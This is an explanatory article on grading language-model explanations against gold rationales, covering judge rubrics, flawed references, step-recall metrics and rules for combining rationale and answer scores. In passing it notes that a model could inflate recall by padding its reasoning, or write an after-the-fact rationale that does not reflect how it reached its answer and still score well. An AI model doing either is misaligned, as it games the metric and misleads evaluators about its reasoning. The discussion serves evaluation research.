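# Scoring a Model's Explanation Against a Gold Rationale: Right Answers, Wrong Reasoning and the 1-to-5 Scale

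## What is scored, and how a judge arrives at a number from 1 to 5

Rationale scoring is a way of evaluating large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An evaluator gives a model a question with a known answer, then grades both the model's answer and its explanation. The evaluator checks the answer against an answer key, which takes only a few lines of code if the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter. The explanation is harder to grade because two correct explanations of the same result can have hardly a word in common. Evaluators with thousands of explanations to grade therefore tend to use a second language model, which reads each one and returns a score, often a whole number from 1 to 5.

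A model's rationale is the explanation it gives for its answer. The model can work through the problem before answering, which is called chain of thought, or answer first and explain afterwards. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which compares several kinds of explanation, uses both. In its explain-afterwards version, the model copies a short answer from a text and then adds one to three sentences on why that answer follows. A gold rationale is the reference explanation for the same question, which experts have written or at least checked. The LLM judge is the model that grades the rationale, and the rubric is the written description of what each score level requires.

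A judge scores the rationale, even though an answer key is cheaper and harder to dispute, mainly because a right answer is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it looks. On a multiple-choice question, a model that reasons badly can still pick the right letter. Chen, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *OMIBench*, a benchmark of Olympiad science and mathematics problems, manually reviewed cases where automatic answer-matching disagreed with an LLM judge. They found that weaker models often reasoned badly but still named a definite option and got credit for it. In a human review of 100 of the problems, reviewers also found logical errors in 46% of the key steps written by two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro. Errors like these don't always change the final answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines model reasoning that contains an error but still ends correctly, so checking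 the final answer would not reveal the error.

### The coin problem

The possible cases are easy to tell apart in a small example: what is the chance of getting exactly two heads in three tosses of a fair coin?

The gold rationale is that three tosses have eight equally likely outcomes, and three of them (HHT, HTH and THH) have exactly two heads, so the chance is 3/8.

A model might write, "Three tosses, eight outcomes, so 3/8." The answer and the eight are right, but the model has used the number of tosses as the numerator instead of the number of sequences with exactly two heads. Both happen to be three, so we can call this answer the fluke. The same method gives 3/8 for three heads in three tosses, when the true chance is 1/8, and 4/16 for exactly two heads in four tosses, when the true chance is 6/16. In general, there are n(n−1)/2 ways to get exactly two heads in n tosses, which equals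 n only when n is 3, so the method gives the right chance of exactly two heads only for three tosses.

Another model correctly lists HHT, HTH and THH, but miscounts the total number of outcomes as six and answers 3/6, or 1/2. We can call this error the slip. It earns nothing under an answer key, but most teachers would give it a good part of the marks because the argument would have been correct with eight instead of six.

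In the last case, both the answer and the idea behind it are wrong. For example, a model might write, "There can be zero, one, two or three heads, so the chance is one in four," but the four head counts are not equally likely.

| | Sound rationale | Unsound rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | HHT, HTH and THH out of eight outcomes: 3/8 | The fluke: "Three tosses, eight outcomes, so 3/8" |
| Wrong answer | The slip: HHT, HTH and THH, out of six outcomes: 1/2 | "Zero, one, two or three heads, so 1/4" |

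With only an answer key, an evaluator can tell whether a model's answer is right but not whether its reasoning is sound. Rationale scoring is meant to assess the reasoning too, by comparing the model's explanation with a gold rationale.

Researchers have separately arrived at much the same grid. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), a study of reasoning behaviours, has a yes-or-no label called "lucky guess" for a correct answer that rests on wrong or irrelevant reasoning, which is the same case as the grid's fluke cell. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) include both mixed cells in their instructions to the judge. A correct answer with poor reasoning can get a low reasoning score, and a wrong answer can get a moderate one if the reasoning is largely logical but contains a critical mistake.

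The word "sound" applies only loosely in the slip's cell. An argument with true premises and valid steps cannot end in a falsehood, so a wrong answer means there was an error somewhere. *TRACE* (2026), which scores the structure of a model's argument, lists ways a high score can go with a wrong answer, including an arithmetic mistake in the last step, a false or outdated premise carried through valid steps, and a misread question. The argument itself could be flawless in only one item on the list, where the model reasons its way to the right option and then selects a different one. Everything else in that cell contains a process error, meaning a wrong step in the reasoning, whatever the final answer. The difference between the columns is therefore a matter of degree, which is a decent argument for using a five-level scale instead of a tick or a cross.

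### One grading call

A grading call sends the judge one prompt and returns one reply. For each rationale, the evaluator creates the prompt by filling in the blanks in the same template.

Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026), in *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, print their whole template along with two real replies. They had small open models solve statistics problems and then had models of the same size grade the solutions. The template opens by casting the judge as a professor of statistics. Three blanks follow the instructions: the question, a correct solution under the label "gold standard", and the solution to grade, which the template attributes to a student. The judge has to score three things separately:

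- correctness, meaning accuracy and agreement with the gold solution
- step-by-step explanation, meaning whether the intermediate steps are clear, well ordered and methodologically right
- interpretation and reasoning, meaning whether the student understands the method and justifies it

The judge gives three scores, each from 0 to 5 with half points allowed. The rubric describes the scores in bands, from 4.5–5 for "excellent" down to 0 for a solution that is fully incorrect or unrelated. The judge's reply must contain the three scores in a set format so that a program can extract them.

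One example from Nagarkar and colleagues is equivalent to the coin problem with an extra toss. An urn holds three white and three black balls, and someone draws four times, putting the ball back each time. What is the chance of drawing exactly two whites? There are six ways to place two whites among four draws, each with chance 1/16, so the gold solution gives 6/16, or 0.375. The solution under review used the same formula and got 3/8. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, gave it 4.5 each for correctness, explanation and reasoning, with a comment that praised the solution on every count and named no fault. Nagarkar and colleagues call this unreasonably harsh, since nothing accounts for the missing half point. That seems fair, though part of the problem is their rubric, which has a single description for both 4.5 and 5 and so gave the judge no written basis for choosing between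 them.

In the other, worse example, a gambler with $50 bets $1 at a time on a fair coin and stops at $0 or $200. The chance of reaching $200 first is 50/200, or 0.25. The solution under review modeled the game as five states $50 apart and computed a stationary distribution, which describes the share of time a process spends in each state in the long run and is the wrong method for a game that stops. Its answer was about 0.0519. The judge had the gold solution and its 0.25 in the prompt but still gave 3.5 each for correctness, explanation and reasoning, which in the rubric's terms is "good", mostly correct with only minor issues. The judge objected only to the starting distribution, and its proposed correction had two entries, though the process has five states.

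In each of the two replies, the judge gave three identical marks, so it did not separate correctness from explanation and reasoning as the template does. Two calls to one small judge can't establish how good judges are in general, and this judge was the weakest of the three that Nagarkar and colleagues tried.

### Quality scores and alignment scores

Comparing a rationale with a gold rationale is a different task from assessing it on its own merits. The statistics template mixes the two, because the judge sees the gold solution but two of the three criteria concern only the student's work. Chen and colleagues separate the tasks by writing two prompts for the same judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The judge gives each rationale two ratings from 1 to 5, a quality score for its own merits and an alignment score for how closely it matches the gold rationale.

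For the quality score, the judge gets the question, the model's answer and the model's rationale, but no gold rationale or answer key. It rates five dimensions from 1 to 5: whether the logic is correct, whether the rationale supports the answer given, whether it makes good use of the information in the question, whether it is clear, and whether the level of detail is right. Each level of each dimension has its own description. For logic, a 5 means every step is valid, a 4 allows minor issues that don't undermine the main conclusion, and a 3 means some important steps are right but there are noticeable gaps or errors. The judge also gives an overall score "considering all aspects together", for which each level is described in only a word or two, from excellent through acceptable to very poor. Chen and colleagues tell the judge not to mark a rationale down merely because the final answer is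 wrong, so long as the reasoning is coherent and uses the information properly. The judge must reply with six numbers and no explanation.

On that wording, the slip should score reasonably well. Its miscount does affect the conclusion, so a 3 for logic looks about right, with higher marks elsewhere. The fluke is harder to score. A judge could defensibly give it a 1 or 2 for logic and a 5 for clarity, since it is short and easy to follow, and no formula determines how those marks combine into an overall score.

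For the alignment score, the judge gets the question, the human reference and the model's rationale. Chen and colleagues direct it to the underlying logic, the order of the steps and the key evidence, and tell it to ignore style and length where the core logic is identical. The five levels, in paraphrase and with a coin rationale that would fit each:

| Score | What the level requires | Coin rationale that fits |
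|---|---|---|
| 5, perfect | Same logic, evidence and steps as the reference; only the style differs | The gold argument in other words |
| 4, high | All the key logical points, with small harmless additions or a slightly different order | The gold argument, plus a list of the other five outcomes |
| 3, partial | The main conclusion and main evidence, but a lesser step is missing or the reasoning differs slightly on the way to the same result | "Two heads can happen in three of the eight outcomes, so 3/8", with no list |
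| 2, low | The correct answer, but by significantly different logic or without critical evidence | The binomial formula: 3 × (1/2)³ = 3/8 |
| 1, none | Contradicts the reference, uses fallacious logic, or ignores specific constraints in the reference | "Zero, one, two or three heads, so 1/4" |

The judge replies with a brief justification and then a whole number.

The binomial formula is a valid argument, but it gets a 2 here because the rubric measures resemblance to the gold rationale. Valid alternative solutions are a persistent problem for this kind of scoring. The fluke fits level 1 because it uses "fallacious logic", but it also fits level 2 because it reaches the correct answer by significantly different logic. The slip has the right evidence and nearly the right logic, but it contradicts the reference on the number of outcomes. Levels 2 and 3 are worded for rationales that reach the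 reference's result, so a literal reader would have to give the slip a 1. The fluke would then score at least as high as the slip, although a teacher would rank the slip higher. GPT-4o may well read the rubric more loosely and give the slip a 3 on general impression, and the rubric's wording doesn't settle which score is right.

A judge can in principle score alignment without being able to solve the problem, because it only has to compare two texts. To score quality, it has to know whether a step is valid, without a reference solution to check it against. GPT-4o itself gets only about 24% of the OMIBench problems right, so its judgments about the logical correctness of Olympiad solutions deserve some caution.

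A medical benchmark also compares judging with and without a gold rationale, but its score is a share instead of a rating from 1 to 5. In *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), physicians and other medical experts broke each gold rationale into separate steps. A judge looks for each step in the model's rationale, and the score is the share of expert steps it finds. As a baseline, a judge grades the same rationales with only the question for reference.

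Counting steps is more concrete than choosing among five descriptions, but it does not fix the problem in the coin example. The gold rationale can be broken into three steps: there are eight outcomes, three of them have two heads, and the ratio is 3/8. The fluke contains the eight and the 3/8, so a judge that matches statements would credit it with two of the three steps. The slip contains only the list of three sequences, so it would get one. If the final ratio is not counted as a step, they tie at one out of two.

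### Other ways to word the scale

The 1-to-5 scale with a sentence per level is a convention, and evaluators vary it. Some add a zero. Kuai and colleagues have their judge mark the chosen option 0 or 1 and the reasoning from 0 to 5, where 0 means no meaningful reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, human annotators and LLM judges look for four steps of legal assessment in the model's text. They rate each step they find from 1 to 5 for how comprehensive it is compared with the Court's own assessment, and give 0 if the step is absent. The zero distinguishes a missing step from a badly done one, whereas both can score 1 on OMIBench's alignment scale.

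*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) replaces the five levels with decimals from 0.0 to 1.0, grouped into bands that are each described in words. The prompt instructs the judge to be highly critical and not to default to a high score, and it reserves 1.0 for reasoning that is elegant and insightful as well as correct. The gold rationale for the coin problem, which is correct but plodding, might not earn a 1.0. A 0.6 on this scale therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a 3 out of 5 in another study, even though the two fractions are equal.

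Judges also differ in whether they explain a score before or after giving it. Chen and colleagues ask for the justification before the alignment score. *Relational Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2026) has GPT-5-mini give three separate 1-to-5 scores to explanations of answers about images, with a short comment after each number. Such a comment is itself a rationale of the explain-afterwards sort. A language model writes its output piece by piece, each piece depending on what came before, so a comment that follows the number cannot have shaped it, although a model that reasons privately before replying may have worked out both in advance.

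Criteria with the same name can measure different things, and "faithfulness" varies the most. For Yamaguchi and Nishida's judge, it means that the rationale describes the image accurately. In OMIBench's quality prompt, it means that the rationale supports the model's answer. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), where GPT-4o-mini rates reasoning on four dimensions, it means that the reasoning is consistent, stays on topic and makes no unjustified leaps. Researchers who study explanations mostly use the word to mean that a rationale accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. None of these three judges can observe that process, so a model could reach 3/8 in a way it never mentions, write out HHT, HTH and THH afterwards, and score 5 for faithfulness on the OMIBench scale.

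## The gold rationale: who writes it, when it is wrong, and other valid solutions

A good reference solution takes a long time to write. For *No Free Labels*, a study of how reference answers affect LLM judges, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had experts in business and finance write 160 questions with full solutions, and each question took about an hour. At that rate, a thousand-question benchmark would take one expert half a year. Evaluators therefore often have a language model write the first draft and ask experts to correct it.

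### Model drafts and expert corrections

Dong, Hong and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *CLR-Bench* for 1,018 college-level questions in computer science and artificial intelligence. Experts prompted GPT-4o to draft the rationales, then reviewed and refined them. The required content varies by question type, and for a multiple-choice question the rationale must explain why the right option is right and why the others are wrong. A model that correctly derives the right option but ignores the others therefore leaves out part of the gold rationale.

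For OMIBench, Chen and colleagues have Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write up to 16 solutions to each problem and keep those that end in the right answer. If all 16 fail, they add the official answer or a solution sketch to the prompt and run the model again. Software discards drafts that are very short or merely restate the answer. Annotators with experience of academic competitions then check the remaining drafts for logic, arithmetic and completeness. They can accept a draft with minor edits, revise it substantially or write a new one, and are told to choose the least intrusive option that produces a good rationale. Another reviewer audits each item, and a senior reviewer settles serious disagreements.

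Drafts here are first checked against the answer key, so a longer version of the fluke from the coin problem would pass, while the slip would be rejected even though an annotator could fix it by changing a six to an eight. Giving the model the official answer in advance carries a similar risk, because the model can then work backwards to an argument that only looks convincing. The soundness of the gold rationale therefore depends almost entirely on the annotators, who have to find the errors in fluent drafts that reach the correct answer.

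Gemini's draft also influences which rationales later count as a good match. If Gemini solves a counting problem with a correct formula, the annotator has no reason to replace it with a list, and the guidelines discourage doing so. The gold rationale then keeps Gemini's method and order of steps, which could favor models that tend to solve problems the same way. The models that Chen and colleagues test include newer Gemini models.

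CLR-Bench looks more exposed to this problem because GPT-4o drafts the gold rationales, helps the experts grade, and is also one of the 40 models tested. GPT-4o ranked seventh on answers alone but third on the score that combines answer and rationale. The open-ended questions probably explain this difference better than favoritism does. GPT-4o answered them badly, which lowered its rank on answers, but every model's combined score on them was so low that they put GPT-4o at little disadvantage. On the other four question types taken together, GPT-4o ranks first with or without the rationale. The rankings therefore give no real sign of favoritism, though they can't rule it out.

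### When the reference is wrong

Subject experts contributed the answers and rationales for Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of 2,500 very hard questions. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts check the problem statement, the answer and the rationale separately. They also ran several models on each question eight times as a cross-check, and in-house experts made the final decision. In the latest version of this audit, 668 questions passed unchanged, 1,143 passed after correction, and 689 remain uncertain.

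Among the 1,832 questions that did not pass at first, most problem statements were valid, but only about half the answers were, and invalid rationales outnumbered valid ones. In mathematics, the reviewers accepted 59.6% of the answers and rejected 65.9% of the rationales. Those shares add up to 125.5%, so at least a quarter of these mathematics questions have a right answer with an invalid rationale. The same arithmetic gives at least a quarter in biology and medicine and more than a third in chemistry.

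Zhai and colleagues also count missing steps and garbled notation as defects, and report that these outweigh outright logical contradictions. Such defects can still mislead a judge that compares a model's rationale with the reference, because the model can't earn credit for a step the reference omits, and its correct formula may not match a garbled one.

The 668 questions that passed unchanged may also have defective rationales. Zhai and colleagues do not automatically exclude a question for a defective rationale, because most evaluators who use Humanity's Last Exam score only the answers. Anyone who wanted to use those rationales as gold rationales would have to check them again.

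One of the corrected questions shows how a bad reference could give correct reasoning a low alignment score. It concerns speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes the next piece of text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question is how often the target accepts if the same model plays both roles. According to the original rationale, the rate is less than 1 because the two roles use different calculations on the graphics chip and the rounding differs slightly. Zhai and colleagues corrected the answer to exactly 1, because the acceptance rule divides one model's probability by the other's, and in theory the two are identical. A model that gave this correct argument would score 1 on OMIBench's alignment scale because it would contradict the original reference.

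On questions where Zhai and colleagues had corrected the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's measured accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and the other models they tested also gained roughly 30 to 40 percentage points. There is no equivalent figure for the effect of bad rationales, because the standard score doesn't include rationales.

Krumdick and colleagues tested the effect of a bad reference more directly. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions: their own 160, plus 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a popular test of conversational ability. Three people marked each response, and an error anywhere made the whole response wrong. Five of the models then served as judges, with one of several references in the prompt:

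- no reference
- an answer that the judge itself had written
- a correct reference that a person had written or corrected
- the same reference with an error planted in it
- a reference for some other question

They measured agreement between judges and people with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If p_o is the share of cases in which the two agree and p_e is the share expected by chance, kappa is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The kappas for GPT-4o, when it had to pick the more correct of two responses, were:

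| Reference in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions GPT-4o got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Human reference | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Without a human reference, GPT-4o judged answers poorly when it couldn't answer the question itself. Giving it its own wrong answer as a reference seems to have been even worse than giving it none, although the margins of error on 0.14 and 0.28 overlap. With a human reference, it judged almost as well on the questions it got wrong as on the others. This is good evidence for using gold rationales on hard benchmarks such as OMIBench, where GPT-4o gets most of the problems wrong.

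A good reference can make up for a weaker judge. When marking a single response as right or wrong, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own references. But when choosing between two responses, GPT-4o scored higher, with 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

Whether the reference is correct seems to matter more than whether a person wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues compared human references with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had already confirmed were right. The kappas were 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, a difference that was not statistically significant. An unrelated reference gave 0.50, no reference 0.46 and a wrong reference 0.21. Judges given a wrong reference tended to reject correct responses that disagreed with it, though they sometimes detected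 the error and overruled the reference.

These results support having a model draft and people check, as long as the checking works. Otherwise, errors can remain, as they did in the original MT-Bench references. GPT-4 wrote those references, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One problem was to find the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. The reference had the right formula but a sign error, which gave an area of zero and led to the false conclusion that the three points lie on a line and form no triangle.

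A model-written reference can still bias a judge after it has been checked. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were more likely to accept wrong responses if they had written them, and that giving a judge its own reference made this bias worse than giving it no reference.

### Valid solutions that don't match

Krumdick and colleagues had their judges decide whether a response was correct, so a response that reached the right answer by another valid method could still pass. An alignment score doesn't allow for other valid methods, although even an easy problem can have several good solutions.

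For the coin problem, the binomial formula, 3 × (1/2)³, counts the same three sequences as the gold rationale without listing them. A symmetry argument gives the same answer without counting those sequences. No heads and three heads each have a 1/8 chance, which leaves 6/8 for one head or two. Swapping heads and tails turns each one-head sequence into a two-head sequence, so one head and two heads are equally likely, at 3/8 each.

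The binomial solution fits level 2 of OMIBench's alignment rubric, but a judge could also defend a 3, because the rubric doesn't define the difference between "slightly different reasoning" and "significantly different logic". The choice depends on whether the judge sees the formula as shorthand for the list or as a separate method. The symmetry argument is much further from the gold rationale, so it would probably get a 2, even though it is valid.

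A correct answer reached through an invalid shortcut can get the same 2 as a valid alternative solution, because the scale explicitly mentions validity only at level 1, with the words "fallacious logic". The rest of the scale concerns distance from the reference, and a valid alternative can be just as far from it as an invalid shortcut. The instruction to ignore style and length makes this worse because it applies only "provided the core logic remains identical", which implies that a different core logic should lower the score.

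When an evaluation tests whether a model follows a prescribed procedure, an explanation that uses a different one should score low. For Olympiad problems, it's hard to see why using a different procedure should lower the score.

The rubric would be fairer if the judge first decided whether the argument was valid and used the lower levels only for errors and gaps. But the judge would have to recognize a valid argument that doesn't resemble its reference, and on hard questions judges perform poorly without a relevant reference. Evaluators could instead supply several gold rationales. Chen and colleagues' drafting stage can already produce more than one candidate with the right answer, but their alignment prompt has a place for only one reference. Even a larger collection couldn't include every valid solution. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker such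 as Lean can verify it without a gold rationale.

### Counting the points a model recovers

Evaluators can avoid the wording of the levels altogether by counting how many points of the gold rationale appear in the model's.

*MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes its reasons from published case reports, in which doctors describe a patient and explain how they reached the diagnosis. OpenAI's o4-mini turned each report into a case description, a numbered list of reasons and a final diagnosis. Wu and colleagues started with 98,994 reports and ended up with 14,489 cases, including 897 for testing. Four physicians reviewed a sample of 100 cases and found 93% of the reasons faithful to the report and clinically relevant.

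For each case, if R is the set of reasons in the report and T is the set of reasons in the model's reasoning, the score is the size of their overlap divided by the size of R:

|R ∩ T| / |R|

Wu and colleagues call the average of this score over all cases reasoning recall.

In one case, a patient developed psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, a disorder in which copper builds up in the body. The doctors diagnosed schizophrenia, and the case report gives three reasons, each of which rules out another cause: a return of the Wilson disease, a side effect of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, and drug use or some other medical condition. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, diagnosed post-transplant psychosis. It ruled out only the Wilson disease, so its recall was 1/3. Recall works well here because the model needed the two missing reasons to look beyond the transplant.

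DeepSeek-R1 had the highest recall of the models tested, at 64.2%. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Wu and colleagues ran each model ten times per case and scored the reasoning from a correct attempt whenever there was one. The judging seems to have been accurate, since a physician who checked 89 of the judge's decisions about whether a reason was present agreed with 84 of them.

In *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, two physicians annotated each of the 500 questions with reasoning steps, and a third settled any disagreements. When a GPT-4o-mini judge had those steps, its scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the model being tested, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Without the steps, the correlations were 0.01 to 0.27, and the judge was far too generous, giving every model an average between 0.82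 and 0.91, while the experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. Grading with the steps took GPT-4o-mini less than an hour and cost about 80 cents, while the experts took roughly 62 hours.

The high correlations need careful interpretation because the experts graded the same way as the judge. The methods section of *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes ten medical professionals checking whether each annotated step was present in the rationale. The judge with a reference worked from the same checklist, whereas the judge without one had to estimate how many steps the question required. The results therefore show that a model can check off a list about as well as a doctor can, but not that the share of items checked off is a good measure of reasoning. Very small judges couldn't do the checking. Three models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters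 gave average scores of 0.70 to 0.89 to rationales that larger judges scored at 0.52 to 0.55.

An example from the same benchmark shows a weakness of recall, which counts every step equally. A man who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke develops a fever, a cough and a new shadow on his chest X-ray. The gold rationale has three steps: the signs suggest a bacterial infection, the timing suggests hospital-acquired pneumonia, and the most common cause in a patient like this is *Staphylococcus aureus*. Llama 3.3 70B gave the first two steps but then chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, so it scored 2/3 despite missing the step that decides the answer.

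Llama also described the patient's white blood cell count of 8,900 as slightly elevated, although it is well within the normal adult range. The gold rationale is also open to criticism, since it cites the same normal count among the signs of infection. Llama's false statement didn't affect its score because recall never penalizes a model for what it adds. In the coin problem, a rationale could give the eight outcomes, the three sequences and the ratio, then add that a coin is more likely to land heads after a run of tails, and still score 3/3.

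Recall also tends to favor long rationales, because adding material can raise it but never lower it. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between the length of a model's reasoning and its recall. Some of that correlation may reflect thoroughness, but a model could also raise its score by mentioning as many diagnoses as possible.

Wu and colleagues decided against the obvious remedy, which is to also measure precision, the share of the model's points that match the reference. They reasoned that a case report needn't contain every good reason for a diagnosis, so a reason missing from the report may still be sound. Recall has a similar problem. The symmetry argument for the coin problem doesn't list the three sequences, so it can match at most two of the three gold points, the same number as the fluke. Wu and colleagues advise reading recall as a measure of how closely a model follows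 clinicians' observed reasoning, not as an absolute standard.

Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) report both recall and doctors' opinions in *MedGuideX*. They trained a medical model on clinical guidelines and tested it on MedCaseReasoning, where its recall was 63%, against 51% for GPT-5.0. Two physicians then compared the two models' rationales, without knowing which model wrote which, on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. Excluding ties, they preferred MedGuideX for completeness 92% of the time, for validity 79% and for clarity 52%. This is roughly what one would expect if recall mainly measures completeness and partly tracks validity. But across the full test set, MedGuideX got only 41% of the diagnoses right, while GPT-5.0 got 55%, so an evaluator who looked only at recall would have preferred the model that was wrong more often.

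## Combining the rationale score with a right or wrong answer

MedGuideX scored better on recall and GPT-5.0 scored better on diagnostic accuracy, so an evaluator who wants a single ranking needs a rule for combining the two kinds of score. Researchers use at least four rules, and the choice can determine which model ranks higher.

Suppose there are N questions. For each one, let a be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be the grade of its rationale, from 0 to 1. If the evaluator treats the five levels of a 1-to-5 rating s as equally spaced, then r = (s − 1)/4. Σ means a sum over all N questions.

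| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Grade rationales only when the answer is right | Σar / Σa |
| Report the two grades separately | Σa / N and Σr / N |
| Multiply them | Σar / N |
| Use a table of credits | Σc(a, r) / N, where the evaluator sets the credit c for each combination |

Grading only the rationales for right answers means the evaluator doesn't have to decide what a good explanation of a wrong answer would look like. But the score then doesn't reflect how often the model is right. A model that gets ten questions out of a hundred right, and explains all ten well, gets a perfect score. Each model is also scored on a different set of questions, and a weak model's set probably contains the easier ones.

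Separate averages for accuracy and rationale quality don't show whether right answers and sound rationales occur on the same questions. If 60% of a model's answers are right and 60% of its rationales are sound, the share of questions with both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about audio recordings, compares accuracy with the mean of six reasoning measures and labels high accuracy with a low reasoning score "Decoration". A large gap between the averages can support such a label. If 90% of answers are right and 20% of rationales are sound, at least 70% of questions have a right answer without a sound rationale. A small gap is much weaker evidence about the overlap, so the evaluator would do better to publish the number of questions with each combination of right or wrong answer and sound or unsound rationale.

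Separate grades are also useful only if the judge doesn't let one influence the other. Kuai and colleagues tell their judge to mark the chosen option without regard to the explanation. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) tells its judge that reasoning can deserve a low score even when it states the correct answer. *Brittlebench* (2026) removes the model's final answer before the judge sees the reasoning. This probably helps less than one might expect, because the prompt contains the correct answer, and the judge can infer the model's answer from reasoning that ends with "three of the eight outcomes".

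Multiplying the rationale score by 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one gives zero to any rationale behind a wrong answer. The average over all questions equals accuracy times the average rationale score on right answers, so a model has to do well on both, but the evaluator can't tell from the product which one is low.

*Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training for Ground-truth-level Natural Language Explanations* (Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the rule for combining the two scores can matter. Its model, OFA-X, answers questions about images and adds a one-line explanation. In one test, the model decides whether a sentence fits a picture. An automatic measure called BERTScore then compares its explanations with human ones for similarity of meaning. The average score was 80.9 for right answers only, 80.6 for all answers, and 65.2 with wrong answers counted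 as zero. Since OFA-X got about 81% of the answers right, its explanations of wrong answers must have averaged about 80 too. BERTScore hardly distinguished the two groups, so the drop to 65.2 almost entirely reflects how often the model answered wrongly.

Plüster and colleagues also report that Palaskar and colleagues described the multiplied score but appear to have published the score for right answers only. For OFA-X, the two scores differ by almost 16 points.

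### Joint scores for questions about images

Joint scoring predates today's chatbots. In *From Recognition to Cognition*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced a benchmark of 290,000 multiple-choice questions about movie stills. A model picks one of four answers and, if that answer is right, one of four rationales. It scores a point only if both choices are right. They call this score Q→AR, for question to answer and rationale. Random guessing would earn 1/4 × 1/4, or 6.25%.

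Their own model chose the right answer 65.1% of the time, the right rationale 67.3% of the time, and both 44.0% of the time. People scored 91%, 93% and 85%. The model's first two figures multiply to 43.8%, so its joint score is about what one would expect if getting the answer right were unrelated to getting the rationale right. One likely reason is that the model always saw the correct answer when choosing a rationale. *Enforcing Reasoning in Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) criticizes models trained this way for predicting the rationale independently of their own answer, and uses the predicted answer instead. Choosing the rationale also required little use of the image, since a text-only model got 64.5% of the rationales right.

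*e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021) had people grade explanations that models wrote. It multiplies a model's task score by the average score of its explanations for right answers, to avoid favoring a model that produces a few good explanations but does poorly on the task. On one set of questions, the model RVT averaged 67.1 for its explanations of right answers, and PJ-X averaged 65.4. But PJ-X answered 76.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.6% for RVT, so PJ-X had the higher combined score, 49.9 to 46.0.

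For each model, people graded 300 explanations of right answers, and some of the questions differed between models. Kayser and colleagues considered using only questions that every model had answered correctly, but the benchmark would then have depended on what the weakest model could answer.

### CLR-Bench's table of credits

For CLR-Bench, Dong and colleagues use the name Q→AR again but allow partial credit. They grade each rationale as full, partial or wrong, and combine the grade with the answer as follows:

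| | Full rationale | Partial rationale | Wrong rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The credit is the rationale grade, halved if the answer is wrong, which is r(1 + a)/2 in the notation above. The joint score is therefore halfway between the multiplied score and the plain average of all rationale grades. A right answer doubles the credit for the rationale but adds no separate credit.

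This scoring is stricter than many teachers' would be. *Physics postgraduate teaching assistants' grading approaches* (2016) compares the marks given to two student solutions, a detailed one with two physics mistakes that cancel out and a brief one with too little reasoning to tell whether the physics is right. Most of the assistants preferred the brief solution. In *The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices* (2021), 15 assistants marked the same pair as quiz answers. Seven gave the detailed solution a higher mark, six favored the brief one, and two marked them equally. The 2016 study argues that the burden of proof should be on the student, so that missing reasoning loses marks, and CLR-Bench places the same burden on the model.

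In the 2024 results, GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, scored 63.31% on answers alone but had a joint score of only 39.00%. Dong and colleagues interpret gaps like this as a sign that models tend to guess. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's right answers may well have been guesses, but the gap is weak evidence that they were.

Incomplete rationales also lower the score. GPT-4 Turbo got 179 of the 217 multiple-choice questions right and earned about 112 points of joint credit on them. That total could come from 45 full rationales, 134 partial ones and none that were wholly wrong, but it could also include 85 wholly wrong ones. Partial grades were probably common, because a full rationale also has to explain why the other options are wrong.

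About 40% of the fall comes from the open-ended questions, where GPT-4 Turbo went from 45.91% to 8.74%. Incomplete rationales can't explain all of that, so many rationales must have received a zero. But these questions have no options to guess from, and none of the 40 models reached a joint score of 14% on them, so the gold rationales or the grading seem at least partly responsible. GPT-4o was prompted to draft the gold rationales for these questions by indicating, in under forty words, what kind of answer would be satisfactory. The drafts could easily resemble marking instructions more than explanations.

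On fill-in-the-blank questions, GPT-4 Turbo scored 50.48% on answers alone and 51.43% on answers and rationales together. The combined score was higher for 33 of the 40 models, which is possible only because a wrong answer can earn credit for its rationale. Qwen1.5 7B Chat, a small open model, went from 13.33% to 33.57%, so at least 43 of its 91 wrong answers must have had a rationale that earned credit.

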